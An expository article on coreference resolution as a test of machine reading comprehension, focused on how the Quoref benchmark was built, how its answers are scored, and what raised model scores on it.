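# Coreference resolution as a test of reading comprehension

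## Why pronouns and alternative names test reading

Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person, place or thing. When a text says that "Robert woke up" before "he went to school", "Robert" and "he" refer to one person. Porada (2025), who uses this example in his thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, notes that researchers have tested computer systems on such links since at least the 1960s. The reasoning behind the tests is that writers name a person once or twice and then use "she", "the minister" or a nickname, so a reader who loses track of who is who soon stops understanding the text. Porada thinks it remains unclear what broader conclusions the tests support.

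One way to run such a test is extractive question answering, in which a system receives a passage and a question and must return a span, a continuous stretch of words from the passage. Much later work follows *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. In one paragraph, precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is the one-word span "gravity". The system gets no list of options, so in a 150-word passage it must choose from 150 × 151 ÷ 2 = 11,325 spans. The format suits benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models, because a program can mark a span far more easily than a free-form reply.

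Quoref (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies this format to coreference. It has more than 24,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, written by crowdworkers who were told to write questions that a reader could answer only by linking two expressions for the same thing. Researchers have since disagreed about how far a high score shows that a model made those links.

### Entities, mentions and chains

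In one Quoref passage, some characters keep a toucan and nickname it "Amigo". When the authorities come to catch "the bird", a character called Liz saves "him" by hiding "him" in her dress.

The toucan is an entity, meaning a person, place, thing or group discussed in a text. A mention is any expression that refers to an entity, and the toucan has six. "Amigo" is a named mention. "The toucan" and "the bird" are nominal mentions, which describe the entity with a common noun. "It" and the two uses of "him" are pronominal mentions. These six mentions make up the toucan's coreference chain, while "her" in "her dress" belongs to Liz's chain. Coreference resolution is the task of determining which mentions refer to the same entity.

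An anaphor is a mention that takes its reference from an earlier one, called its antecedent. "The bird" is an anaphor whose antecedent is "the toucan", and resolving it requires knowing that toucans are birds. A pronoun gives the reader less to go on, since "him" would fit any male character. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, rank proper names as the most informative mentions, followed by common nouns and then pronouns. This difference makes a test question possible. Quoref's question about the toucan is which character hides in Liz's dress. The text near the dress contains only "him", and the name that answers the question is further back in the chain of mentions.

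Linguists disagree about which phrases belong in a chain. Wu and colleagues reproduce an example from CoNLL-2012, a large collection of texts with chains marked by hand. The speaker begins "My mother was Thelma Wahl" and goes on to describe her. The chain consists of "My mother" and three uses of "she". It leaves out "Thelma Wahl", which a reader with no training in linguistics would surely include. Porada counts such competing definitions among the main reasons coreference tests are hard to interpret.

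### The Motteux passage

Wu and colleagues illustrate Quoref with two sentences about the Sandringham estate. In the first, Henry Hoste Henley dies without children in 1834, and "John Motteux, a London merchant" buys the estate. In the second, Motteux, who also has no heirs, leaves it to a son of "his close friend, Emily Lamb", the wife of Lord Palmerston. The task is to give the first name of Lamb's close friend, which is "John".

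The passage identifies whose friendship it was only with the pronoun "his". To get from there to "John", a reader has to link "his" to "Motteux" at the start of the same sentence, and then "Motteux" to "John Motteux" in the sentence before. The shared surname makes the second link easy. A careless reader could link the pronoun to Henley instead, because he is also a man without heirs and was the previous owner of the estate. The question refers only to "the person", so it gives no clue about gender.

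A reader who only matches words would find "close", "friend" and "Lamb" together in the second sentence and look there for a first name. The only one is "Emily", which is wrong because it would make Lamb her own close friend. A slightly cleverer reader would rule out Emily but still have to guess between Henry and John.

### From right answers to comprehension

Such questions ask about a fact stated beside a pronoun or description, while the name that answers the question appears elsewhere in the passage. Matching the question's words against the passage therefore leads to the sentence with the fact, which does not contain the answer. The reader has to trace the pronoun or description back to the name. If the passage contains several people of the right kind, guessing does not work well either, so a reader who answers many such questions correctly has probably traced the references.

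Each part of this can fail. The name may be closer to the fact than the question writer noticed. In another Quoref passage, a hired killer called Frankie loses his nerve and calls his employers to tell them that "he wants to quit the job", and the question is who wants to quit their job. In principle, the reader has to resolve "he", but "Frankie" appears a few words earlier in the same sentence, which contains no other name, so Wu and colleagues count this as a question that simple word overlap can answer.

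A question may also fail to test coreference because the paragraph contains only one possible answer. Dasigi and colleagues describe a paragraph that mentions a single city, Bristol, and includes the words "the city was bombed". The question is "Which city was bombed?" A system that recognises city names can answer from the words "Which city" alone, without working out that "the city" refers to Bristol.

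The weakest part of the argument is probably the last inference, that a reader who answers correctly has followed the chain of references. This holds only if a reader who does not follow the chain must be matching words or guessing at random. A model may have learned some other habit that does better than either, such as choosing the most frequent name, and nobody can list all such habits in advance.

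*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test of whether a question requires a particular reading skill. The test removes from the passage whatever the skill works on, which for pronoun resolution means the personal and possessive pronouns. If a model that answered the question correctly still does so after the deletion, the question did not require the skill. A failure shows only that this model relied on the pronouns. Another model may manage without them, so no number of failing models can prove that the question requires coreference.

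### Why SQuAD seldom tested reference

Most SQuAD questions don't require readers to resolve pronouns or alternative names, because the fact and the answer are in the same sentence. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, read 50 randomly chosen SQuAD questions and judged 98% of them answerable from the passage. Of those, 92% needed only one sentence, 6% needed two, and 2% needed three or more. They then trained a model on only the sentence that contained the answer. It reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer) of 85.1, against 83.1 for the same model with the whole paragraph. Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each SQuAD passage, which often puts a pronoun before its antecedent, and their model's score fell by only 1.3%.

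Fifty questions is a small sample, but the labels that Rajpurkar and colleagues gave to 192 of their own questions support the same conclusion. They judged that 13.6% involved an anaphor or some other combination of several sentences. A pronoun tests reference only when the reader must resolve it to find the answer, and even their example from this group doesn't require that. The question asks what collection the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold. One sentence of the passage names the galleries, and a later one reads "They hold the UK's biggest national collection of material about live performance". The answer is in the same sentence as "They", and the question shares the words "hold" and "collection" with that sentence, so a word matcher can find the answer without working out what "They" refers to.

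The instructions to SQuAD's crowdworkers probably explain a good deal of this. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The interface urged them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. These measures reduce the word overlap between a question and the sentence it is based on, but workers still had no reason to connect two sentences, and the quickest way to write five questions was to base each on a single sentence. Dasigi and colleagues conclude that most reading benchmarks before Quoref mainly tested local structure, roughly who did what to whom within a sentence.

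Some earlier tests contained plenty of coreference. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reproduces a hand count in which 6.2% of SQuAD questions called for coreference resolution, against 57.5% in MCTest, a set of short stories with multiple-choice questions. The higher share in MCTest is unsurprising, since stories often use pronouns for their characters. But MCTest has only 660 stories with four questions each, which Rajpurkar and colleagues considered too few to train the models of the time. The survey also warns that such skill categories are subjective. An annotator's judgment that a question calls for coreference resolution is also weaker evidence than a test of whether a model can answer the question without it.

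### Skilled and less skilled human readers

Psychologists ask people the same kind of question. In *Gender Cue Effects in Children's Pronoun Processing*, Eilers, Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder (2019) had 70 Berlin schoolchildren read short German sentences in third grade, at about eight years old, and again a year later. In some sentences, gender showed whom the pronoun referred to, as in "Paul envied Tessa because she had a pool at home". In others, such as "Paul envied Theo because he had a pool at home", the pronoun could grammatically refer to either boy, and only the meaning of "envied" points to Theo. After each sentence, the children answered a question such as "Who had a pool?" by choosing between the two names.

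The children picked the intended person 87% of the time when gender helped and 76% when it did not. Reading skill made a larger difference. Children who scored one standard deviation above average on a standard reading test got 92% right, and those one standard deviation below average got 63%. Guessing between the two names would get 50% right on average. A group of 25 adults picked the intended person 97% of the time.

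Children did better when the right answer was the second person mentioned in the sentence (75%) than when it was the first (67%). Eilers and colleagues suspect that many simply chose whoever came last, although they treat this analysis as exploratory. This shortcut sometimes gives the right answer without the skill that the question should test. The researchers also tracked the children's eyes and found that good readers looked back from the pronoun more often when its gender was informative (20% of the time, against 12% when it was not). Poor readers showed no such difference. The better readers therefore seem to have done some of the linking when they reached the pronoun, before they were asked a question.

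In children, following references and understanding texts seem to go together. Elbro, Oakhill and colleagues (2017), in *Aspects of pronominal resolution as markers of reading comprehension*, found that the ability to say what pronouns refer to explained differences in comprehension among 123 French eight-year-olds, even after they controlled for word decoding, vocabulary and knowledge of syntax. This suggests that general language ability does not fully account for the link. The finding may not carry over to machines, because skills that develop together in a child need not develop together in a model that learned from text alone.

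### Answering, resolving and using

Work with children also shows why a right answer doesn't prove that the reader resolved the pronoun. In *Understanding of anaphoric relations in skilled and less skilled comprehenders*, Yuill and Oakhill (1988) asked seven- and eight-year-olds both direct questions about an anaphor ("what does 'he' stand for here?") and general questions about the story ("Who carried his rod to the bus stop?"). Poor comprehenders did worse on both. But as Joseph, Bremner and colleagues (2015) point out in *Working memory, reading ability and the effects of distance and typicality*, a longer gap between anaphor and antecedent led to more errors on the direct questions and had a much weaker effect on the general ones. The two kinds of question evidently measure somewhat different things. The boy with the rod is Bill, and the story is about his fishing trip, so a child could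 plausibly answer "Bill" without resolving the pronoun.

Joseph and colleagues add that a child who answers correctly might not have resolved the anaphor without being asked the question. In their eye-tracking experiment, 30 children aged ten and eleven read short paragraphs in which, for example, "the vehicle" referred back to a truck or a crane. When the antecedent was an unusual example of its kind, like the crane, and another sentence separated it from the anaphor, the researchers found no sign in the children's eye movements that they had made the link.

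A model answers the question about Lamb's friend correctly if it returns "John". It resolves the reference if it works out that "his" and "John Motteux" refer to the same man, which a tester can partly check by asking who "his" refers to. It uses the resolved reference if its answer comes from that link. A model can return "John" by a lucky guess between Henry and John. It can also identify "his" correctly when asked and still answer "Emily" to the question about Lamb. The hardest case to detect is a model that gets both right but bases its answer on something else, such as Motteux being the most prominent person in the passage. To tell that model from one that uses the link, a tester has to change the passage, for example by making Henley the one with the close friend, and see whether the answer changes to "Henry".

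## How Quoref's questions were written

Dasigi and colleagues, who built Quoref at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, expected crowdworkers to find coreference hard to learn because linguists disagree about its details. They therefore gave workers plain instructions and examples instead of a linguist's rulebook. They also expected that workers who understood coreference could still write questions that gave away the answer, for example by copying a phrase from the sentence that contains it, so they ran a model in the background to detect such questions.

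### Choosing the paragraphs

All of Quoref's paragraphs come from English Wikipedia. About 40% are plot summaries of English-language films. The rest come from articles on art and architecture, geography, history and music that Wikipedia's editors have marked as "featured" for their quality. Dasigi and colleagues took so many film plots because a plot usually has many characters, which made hard questions easier to find. In a plot with four men, "he" could refer to any of them, while a paragraph about a cathedral may mention only one building that "it" could plausibly refer to.

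Quoref includes film plots because their references are hard to resolve, so its mix of passages does not show how often such references come up in ordinary reading. It also contains no news reports, conversations or letters, so a score on it applies to encyclopedia prose.

### Instructions for the workers

Dasigi and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and used a two-stage selection to find 21 who clearly understood the job. In each session, a worker could choose among four film plots or five other paragraphs, wrote ten questions in about 20 minutes, and earned $7. This allowed about two minutes per question, compared with less than one for SQuAD's workers. The small pool probably improved quality, but each worker wrote an average of about 1,160 questions, so one person's phrasing habits could recur throughout the data. Dua, Singh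 and Gardner (2020), in *Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension*, call this kind of repetition annotator bias.

The instructions told workers to find phrases that refer to the same person, place or thing, and to write questions that would show whether a reader had understood this. They also gave examples, at the risk that workers would treat them as templates. One paired a paragraph about the Pyramid of Unas in Egypt with the question "What is significant due to the discovery of Pyramid Texts?" The sentence stating this begins with "It", so the reader has to go back a sentence for the name. Another of the good examples is weaker. It asks for the person "whose pyramid was built in North Saqqara", and the relevant sentence begins "Unas built his pyramid", so a reader can find the name without working out who "his" refers to.

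The bad examples came from a paragraph about Barack Obama's 2004 Senate campaign. "Who withdrew from the race in June 2004?" is bad because the name, Jack Ryan, is in the same sentence as the fact. "Whose memoir was called Dreams from My Father?" requires the reader to resolve "his memoir", but it is bad because "Barack Obama", "Obama" and "Senator Obama" are all correct. Any extractive test of coreference has this problem, since a chain usually contains several wordings of the same answer. Some Quoref questions avoid it by specifying the form of the answer. The Motteux question, for example, asks for a first name.

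After writing a question, the worker highlighted the answer in the paragraph as one or more spans. Workers did not have to mark the mentions that the question was meant to link, and the answer did not have to be one of them. In one passage, a man called Amos remembers his mother Fania and his father Arieh, and later "she kills herself by overdose". The question is "How does Arieh's wife die?" To find the answer, "kills herself by overdose", the reader has to connect "she", "Fania" and "his mother".

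Skipping this step presumably saved time and spared workers a job that resembles linguistic annotation, but it left no record of which link each question was meant to test. The *Dataset Card for "quoref"* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, shows a sample record based on the plot of a film about a hired killer named Frankie. The question is which person "has until New Year's Eve to perform a hit". The record contains the question, the passage, its title and web address, the answer "Frankie" and the answer's position, character 1,633. In the plot, the supervisor tells "him" that "he" has until New Year's Eve, but the record doesn't mark either pronoun. A tester who wants to compare pronouns with descriptions, or near antecedents with distant ones, has to reread the passages.

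Dua and colleagues later filled part of this gap by paying workers $200 to highlight the chains behind the answers to 2,000 training questions. That is 10 cents per question, compared with about 70 cents for writing one. At that rate, chains for all of Quoref would have added about $2,400 to a cost of roughly $17,000. Dua and colleagues think collecting the chains along with the questions might have been cheaper still, because the workers would already have read the passage.

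The workers could also link two mentions within one sentence. *Releasing the CRaQAn (Coreference Resolution in Question-Answering)* (2023), which introduces a later dataset, counts this as a limitation because it means Quoref can't be used to measure what a system loses when software splits a document into sentences. It also criticises the uneven quality of the crowdsourced questions.

### The model in the background

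As workers wrote each question, a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, tried to answer it. This version had been trained to answer questions on SQuAD. Workers could not submit a question if the model's answer matched theirs. Dasigi and colleagues took the idea from DROP, a 2019 reading benchmark whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. They chose this model because it seemed the most effective of those that responded quickly enough.

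Quoref's creators chose a SQuAD-trained model because it follows obvious word overlap well and, they believed, handles coreference poorly. If it answered a question correctly, the wording probably gave the answer away. The instructions warned workers that a wrong answer from the model did not make a question good.

### Size and splits

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 19,399 | 2,418 | 2,537 |
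| Paragraphs | 3,771 | 454 | 477 |
| Average paragraph length (tokens) | 384 | 381 | 385 |
| Answers with several spans | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Quoref has 24,354 questions on 4,702 paragraphs, or about five per paragraph, divided into training, development and test sets. A passage has about 384 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which is long enough for a name to be several sentences away from a fact about the person or thing it refers to. Researchers train models on the training set and compare versions on the development set. AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's language software project, kept the test set hidden and scored submitted models automatically, so nobody could tune a model to the test answers.

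About 2,500 test questions are enough to rank models reasonably well. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand reliable questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Whether the higher-scoring model is also better at coreference depends on what the questions require.

### Polo in Constantinople

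Dasigi and colleagues introduce the dataset with a paragraph about Byzantine games. It begins with tavli, "a game known in English as backgammon", then turns to the nobles' love of horsemanship, "particularly tzykanion, now known as polo". Tzykanion came from Persia, and an emperor built a Tzykanisterion, a "stadium for playing the game", in Constantinople. Several emperors appear next, including Basil I, who "excelled at it". The last sentence lists other cities that had such stadiums.

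The first of three questions is "What is the Byzantine name of the game that Emperor Basil I excelled at?" The answer is "tzykanion". A reader has to trace "it" in the paragraph back through "the game" to the name two sentences earlier. The question is well made because the paragraph also mentions tavli, another game with a Byzantine name. The sentence about tavli contains both "Byzantine" and "game", so a reader who only matches words could easily pick the wrong game. Asking for the Byzantine name rules out "polo" as an answer.

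The next question is "What are the names of the sport that is played in a Tzykanisterion?", and its answer is two spans, "tzykanion" and "polo". The reader is meant to resolve "the game" in the stadium's description. But a reader can find the sport without resolving any coreference, by noticing that "Tzykanisterion" and "tzykanion" begin with the same seven letters.

The third question, "What cities had tzykanisteria?", has five answers: Constantinople, Trebizond, Sparta, Ephesus and Athens. All five names are in the last sentence, which begins "Aside from Constantinople and Trebizond, other Byzantine cities". Dasigi and colleagues admit that the kind of reference here is more nebulous. The phrase "other Byzantine cities" covers only three of the five, so the reader has to understand "aside from" and collect the members of a group. That is a useful reading skill but only loosely a matter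 of coreference. Dasigi and colleagues nevertheless use this question on their conference poster as their example of resolving a nominal mention.

### The check of 100 questions

To find out what the workers had produced, Dasigi and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen questions from the training set. They judged that a reader could not answer 78 of them without resolving coreference. They also counted the kinds of reference involved:

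- 69% involved pronouns. In one film plot, Declan fights "them", and the reader has to work out that "them" means three van thieves.
- 54% involved nominal mentions. When Diana defies "her mother", the reader needs the earlier statement that Hippolyta had a daughter called Diana.
- 32% involved both, like the question about the toucan in Liz's dress.
- 10% also needed common sense. The passage about Fania and Arieh never mentions that they are married, and the reader infers it from their being Amos's parents.

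In total, 91 questions are labeled as involving pronouns, nominal mentions, or both (69 + 54 − 32). Only 78 require the reader to resolve a reference, so some of the labeled questions must be answerable without doing so.

The other 22 questions involve coreference without requiring it, like "Which city was bombed?", asked about a paragraph whose only city is Bristol. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a question begins "What year" and the passage contains only one year, a model can answer without using the rest of the question. The paper suggests counting the candidate answers of each type when selecting passages. Quoref's film plots mention many people, but its procedure did not ensure that a paragraph about a bombed city mentioned any other city.

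The 78% figure comes from a sample of 100, so it has a margin of error of about eight points either way. If it is right, some 5,000 of Quoref's questions don't need coreference. The true number is probably higher, because people are bad at spotting shortcuts. For *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021), four language-processing practitioners searched other datasets for questions that seemed to require coreference. One question they found asks where someone was born. The passage mentions only two places, Germany and the United States, and only Germany appears with the verb "born", so a model can answer without knowing who the person is.

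### What an adversary model can remove

The Bristol question is in the finished dataset, so the adversary must have got it wrong, even though the giveaway is very simple. This is a weakness in a procedure that relied on the adversary to catch giveaways. Still, there are good reasons to use one. Gardner, who also worked on Quoref, and colleagues argue that a trained model learns a dataset's shortcuts without anyone having to list them. Rejecting questions the model answers correctly then pushes new questions away from the patterns that help models on SQuAD. The workers also see when the model succeeds, and learn to ask harder questions.

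There is evidence that writing questions against a model changes what people write. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions against three models of increasing strength. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of a sample of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of questions written against even the weakest of the three models. These workers could beat the model in any way they liked, and their questions involved paraphrase, outside knowledge and comparisons. Quoref's workers had to stick to coreference. Bartolo and colleagues regard this restriction as limiting the adversary's reach, but it seems to be an advantage in a test of one skill.

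The main objection is that an adversary removes only the shortcuts it has learned, so the remaining questions may contain others, as Wu and colleagues point out. They add that the adversary may have failed on Quoref questions for reasons unrelated to coreference, because it had learned different verbal cues from SQuAD or because the text and questions were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is a plausible explanation, since SQuAD questions average about ten words and Quoref's average 17 tokens, and many of Quoref's are about film plots. When Dasigi and colleagues trained BERT on Quoref itself, it gave exactly the right answer to more than half of the test questions. They suggest that BERT may have had some ability to resolve coreference that SQuAD didn't require, and that cues in Quoref that gave away answers may also have helped.

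A SQuAD-trained model returns a single span, so it could not have fully answered questions with several answer spans, such as the one about the five cities with tzykanisteria. Unless the interface also counted partial matches as correct, every such question would have passed the adversarial check, however easy it was.

Which questions beat the model also depends partly on chance. Bartolo and colleagues took the BERT model that their workers had beaten and trained it ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. By design, the original had answered none of the workers' questions correctly. The retrained copies got 19% to 20% of them exactly right, so about a fifth of the questions that beat one training run would not reliably beat another. Bartolo and colleagues recommend using several adversaries at once. Dasigi and colleagues remark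 that a SQuAD-trained BERT would score zero on Quoref, but this is strictly true only of the copy they used.

Bowman and Dahl's objection is more fundamental. An adversary blocks every question it answers correctly, including those it answers by the intended skill. If the SQuAD-trained BERT could already resolve some easy pronouns, those questions are missing from Quoref, and the benchmark no longer covers the whole skill. Blocking these questions also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail on 20 of 100 ordinary questions, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of only the first model's 20 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally good. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a milder form of this effect on two other datasets, where the method lowered scores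 in general but tended to lower the adversary's most. A comparison on Quoref between BERT and a different kind of model may therefore be somewhat unfair to BERT.

Gardner and colleagues still favour the method, though they acknowledge that workers may simply reword a question until the model fails. It seems to work well for getting workers to stop copying sentences, but much less well for showing that the questions the model fails to answer need coreference.

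### A few mentions or the full chain

The traditional way to test coreference is to mark every chain in a text by hand and compare a system's chains with the result. The standard English collection is OntoNotes, which supplied the texts for CoNLL-2012. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) sets out the rules for marking OntoNotes. Annotators link names, definite descriptions and pronouns, and sometimes verbs, as when "grew" and "this growth" refer to the same event. They don't link an organisation to its members, or a subject to a description that follows "is" or "was", which is why "Thelma Wahl" is missing from the chain that begins with "My mother".

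Zeldes (2021), in *Can we Fix the Scope for Coreference?*, explains that the OntoNotes project made these exclusions because it wanted annotators to agree about 90% of the time, and they often disagreed on the excluded cases. As a result, annotators can leave repeated general terms unlinked, such as two mentions of "program trading" in one article. Zeldes argues that systems learn odd behaviour from such gaps. Even with these rules, two annotators working separately on English texts reached agreement scores of only 78 to 89 out of 100, depending on the type of text. When Pradhan and colleagues classified 15,000 disagreements, they attributed a quarter to genuine ambiguity.

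Quoref's workers did not follow annotation rules like those of OntoNotes. Dasigi and colleagues describe Quoref's notion of coreference as less comprehensive than full annotation but also less conservative. In the polo paragraph, for example, OntoNotes annotators would probably leave "polo" out of the chain because it follows "now known as", and OntoNotes treats a name introduced by "called" as a description. Quoref accepts "polo" as an answer, as most readers would.

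Dasigi and colleagues also argue that this looser notion makes linguistic training unnecessary, and *ezCoref* (Gupta, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) provides some support. Crowdworkers took a tutorial of about 20 minutes that covered only uncontroversial cases, then marked chains in 240 short passages. Their chains agreed with the experts' by more than 90% on a standard measure. Where the workers differed from the experts, they sometimes agreed among themselves, for instance by linking repeated uses of a general "you" that OntoNotes ignores. Gupta and colleagues had screened out workers who did badly on a trial passage, and software had already marked the mentions, so writing a good Quoref question is probably harder.

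Full chains show a tester exactly which links a system missed and whether it does worse on pronouns than on names. But the score measures agreement with one set of guidelines, and doesn't show whether the system can use a link to find anything out. A Quoref question does test this, but it involves only a few of the passage's mentions, and a wrong answer is hard to diagnose because the model may have misread the pronoun, missed the relevant sentence or highlighted the wrong words. Correct answers can be just as ambiguous. In the Bristol paragraph, a model gets credit on Quoref for answering "Bristol" even if it didn't link "the city" to "Bristol", which a test on full chains would require.

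## Scoring the answers and what raised the scores

A program scores a Quoref answer by comparing its words with the reference answer that the question writer highlighted. It reports exact match (EM), the share of questions on which the two texts are identical, and F1, an average that gives partial credit for shared words. It does not check what the words refer to. This is odd in a test of coreference, because a passage often contains several expressions for the right answer and only one of them earns full marks.

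### Exact match and F1

Before comparing the texts, the program applies the rules that Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote for SQuAD. It puts both texts in lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The Academy" and "academy" count as identical. For F1, it then counts the words that the texts share. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference answer. F1 combines the two:

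F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Motteux question asks for a first name, and the reference answer is "John". If a model returns "John Motteux", one of its two words is right, so precision is 0.5. Recall is 1 because the answer contains the only reference word. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and EM is 0, so adding the surname lowers both scores even though the model picked the right man.

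About a tenth of Quoref's answers have several spans. Quoref scores these with the method Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) devised for their own benchmark, *DROP*. The scoring program pairs each reference span with at most one span from the model, starting with the pair that overlaps most, then computes F1 for each pair and takes the average. For example, the reference gives two names for the sport played in a Tzykanisterion, "tzykanion" and "polo". A model that returns only "polo" scores 1 on one span and 0 on the other, which averages 0.5.

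The method can score a more complete answer lower than a less complete one. Five cities had tzykanisteria, so a model that returns only "Sparta" scores 0.2. A model that returns "Sparta, Ephesus, and Athens" as a single span has found three of the five, but the program pairs that four-word span with only one city. The pair scores 0.4, which averages to 0.08 over the five cities.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | EM | F1 | What happened |
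|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | John Motteux | 0 | 0.67 | Right man, unwanted surname |
| John | his | 0 | 0 | Right man, but only a pronoun |
| John | Emily | 0 | 0 | Wrong person |
| tzykanion; polo | polo | 0 | 0.5 | One span missing |
| five cities | Sparta, Ephesus, and Athens | 0 | 0.08 | Three cities in one span |

The score of 0 for "his" is defensible, since the question tests whether the model can get from the pronoun to the name. A 0 is harder to defend when the model gives a description that identifies the entity. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films. Two male drug dealers come to collect a package, and the question is who comes. The reference answer is "drug dealers" and a model answered "two men". People rated this answer five out of five, but it scored 0 on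 two standard measures of word overlap. Its F1 would also be 0, because the two phrases share no words.

Wrong answers can score well too. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model answered "tip A" when the right answer was "tip B", and its F1 was 0.66. The score is probably 0.66 rather than 0.5 because the scoring deletes articles, which removes the "A" and leaves only "tip". Film plots raise a similar problem when relatives share a surname. "Mathew Knowles" scores 0.5 against "Beyoncé Knowles", although they are father and daughter.

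Actual errors on Quoref show the same mixture. Huang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Tracing Origins*, print three typical errors by a model that they trained on it:

- One question asks whose honor code a lawyer attacks. The reference answer is "the academy" and the model answered "West Point". The passage is about West Point cadets, so these are the same institution, and the answer scores 0.
- Another asks for the last name of the person who went on a career hiatus. The model answered "Beyoncé", which is the right person but the wrong part of her name. The surname "Knowles" appears in the passage only with her father, so the answer again scores 0.
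- The last asks for the names of three women. The model gave two, because Huang and colleagues had limited its answers to two items during training. It scores 0.67.

Huang and colleagues attribute the West Point error to the coreference software their model relied on, which failed to link "its" to "the academy". The answer still names the right entity. A Quoref score therefore mixes mistakes in identifying the entity with mistakes in wording the answer, and both can lower the score by the same amount.

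### The 2019 scores and the human estimate

Dasigi and colleagues trained four models on Quoref and evaluated them on its hidden test set. QANet, a 2018 model that learned only from question-answering data, reached an F1 of 38.9. Feeding it BERT's representations of the words raised this to 47.2. BERT itself reached 66.4, and XLNet, another pretrained language model, reached 70.5. A version of BERT given only the passages, not the questions, still scored 29.3.

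To measure human performance, Dasigi and colleagues answered 400 of the test questions themselves and scored their answers with the same program. Their EM was 86.75, so 347 answers matched the reference exactly and 53 did not. Their F1 was 93.4, so those 53 answers must have averaged about 0.5 out of 1. Many of them were probably right or nearly right in substance, with a word too many or a span missing. XLNet's inexact answers averaged only 0.23, so many more of them must have been simply wrong.

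The people whose answers produced the human score had designed the test and knew its conventions, so ordinary readers might do worse. With 400 questions, the margin of error on EM is about three points either way. The 93.4 is best read as what careful experts score under this scoring program, and it suggests that even a model with perfect comprehension would fall short of 100.

### What took the score from 66 to 87

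Within about a year, the best F1 on the test set rose from XLNet's 70.5 to 86.7, 20 points above the BERT baseline. Most of the steps from BERT's score to 86.7 come from two papers. In *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced CorefBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on repeated nouns, and trained stronger versions of the ordinary models for comparison. In *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions*, Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2020) introduced TASE (tag-based span extraction), which lets a model return any number of spans. In the table of both papers' results, each row changes roughly one thing.

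| Model | Test F1 | Gain over row above |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size, 2019 baseline | 66.4 | |
| The same with an extra layer and a way to return several spans | 68.6 | 2.2 |
| The same with the large BERT | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| The same with the large RoBERTa | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Large RoBERTa with TASE | 86.1 | 4.0 |
| Large RoBERTa with CorefBERT's pretraining and TASE | 86.7 | 0.6 |

Of the 20-point gain over BERT, 13.5 points came from replacing the underlying language model with a stronger one, the large version of RoBERTa. Dasigi and colleagues had used the base-size BERT because the large one did not fit in their graphics cards' memory. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, and their large versions are about equal in size, but Facebook trained RoBERTa for longer on more text. Neither the larger size nor the extra training was specific to coreference.

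In 2019, Dasigi and colleagues suggested that more pretraining text might not be enough for coreference. XLNet had learned from nearly ten times as much text as BERT but beat it by only 4.1 points of F1, a smaller gain than on other reading benchmarks. RoBERTa's score of 82.1 makes their conclusion look premature, but it does not show what RoBERTa did better. RoBERTa may have resolved more pronouns, found the relevant sentence more reliably, or made better use of shortcuts in the questions.

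The gain from TASE is much easier to explain. An ordinary extractive model gives each word in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, and returns the single span with the highest product of the two. TASE labels every word instead. In the simpler of its two schemes, the label is I if the word belongs to the answer and O if not, and each unbroken run of I's becomes one span. In the phrase "tzykanion, now known as polo", the correct labels are I for "tzykanion", O for the next three words and I for "polo".

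Segal and colleagues split their results on the development set by type of question. Both versions in this comparison used the large RoBERTa:

| Development-set questions | Single-span model, EM | TASE, EM | Single-span model, F1 | TASE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Several spans in the answer | 0.0 | 59.3 | 37.4 | 80.0 |
| One span in the answer | 81.4 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.4 |

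EM did not change on questions with a single-span answer. Questions with several spans make up 9.1% of the development set and account for the whole gain in EM and about 3.9 of the 4.2 points gained in F1. The single-span model could not have given a complete answer to these questions even if it had resolved every reference in them, so the tagging model may have understood the passages no better. Before TASE, comparing a model that could return several spans with one that could not partly meant comparing output formats.

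### Training aimed at coreference

CorefBERT is the clearest attempt to raise the score by improving the model's coreference resolution. BERT's ordinary pretraining hides random words in a text and has the model guess them. Ye and colleagues added a second exercise, which uses software to find repeated nouns in a Wikipedia passage and hides one occurrence, such as the second "Claire" in a passage that mentions her twice. The model has to fill the gap by pointing to another occurrence of the same word in the passage.

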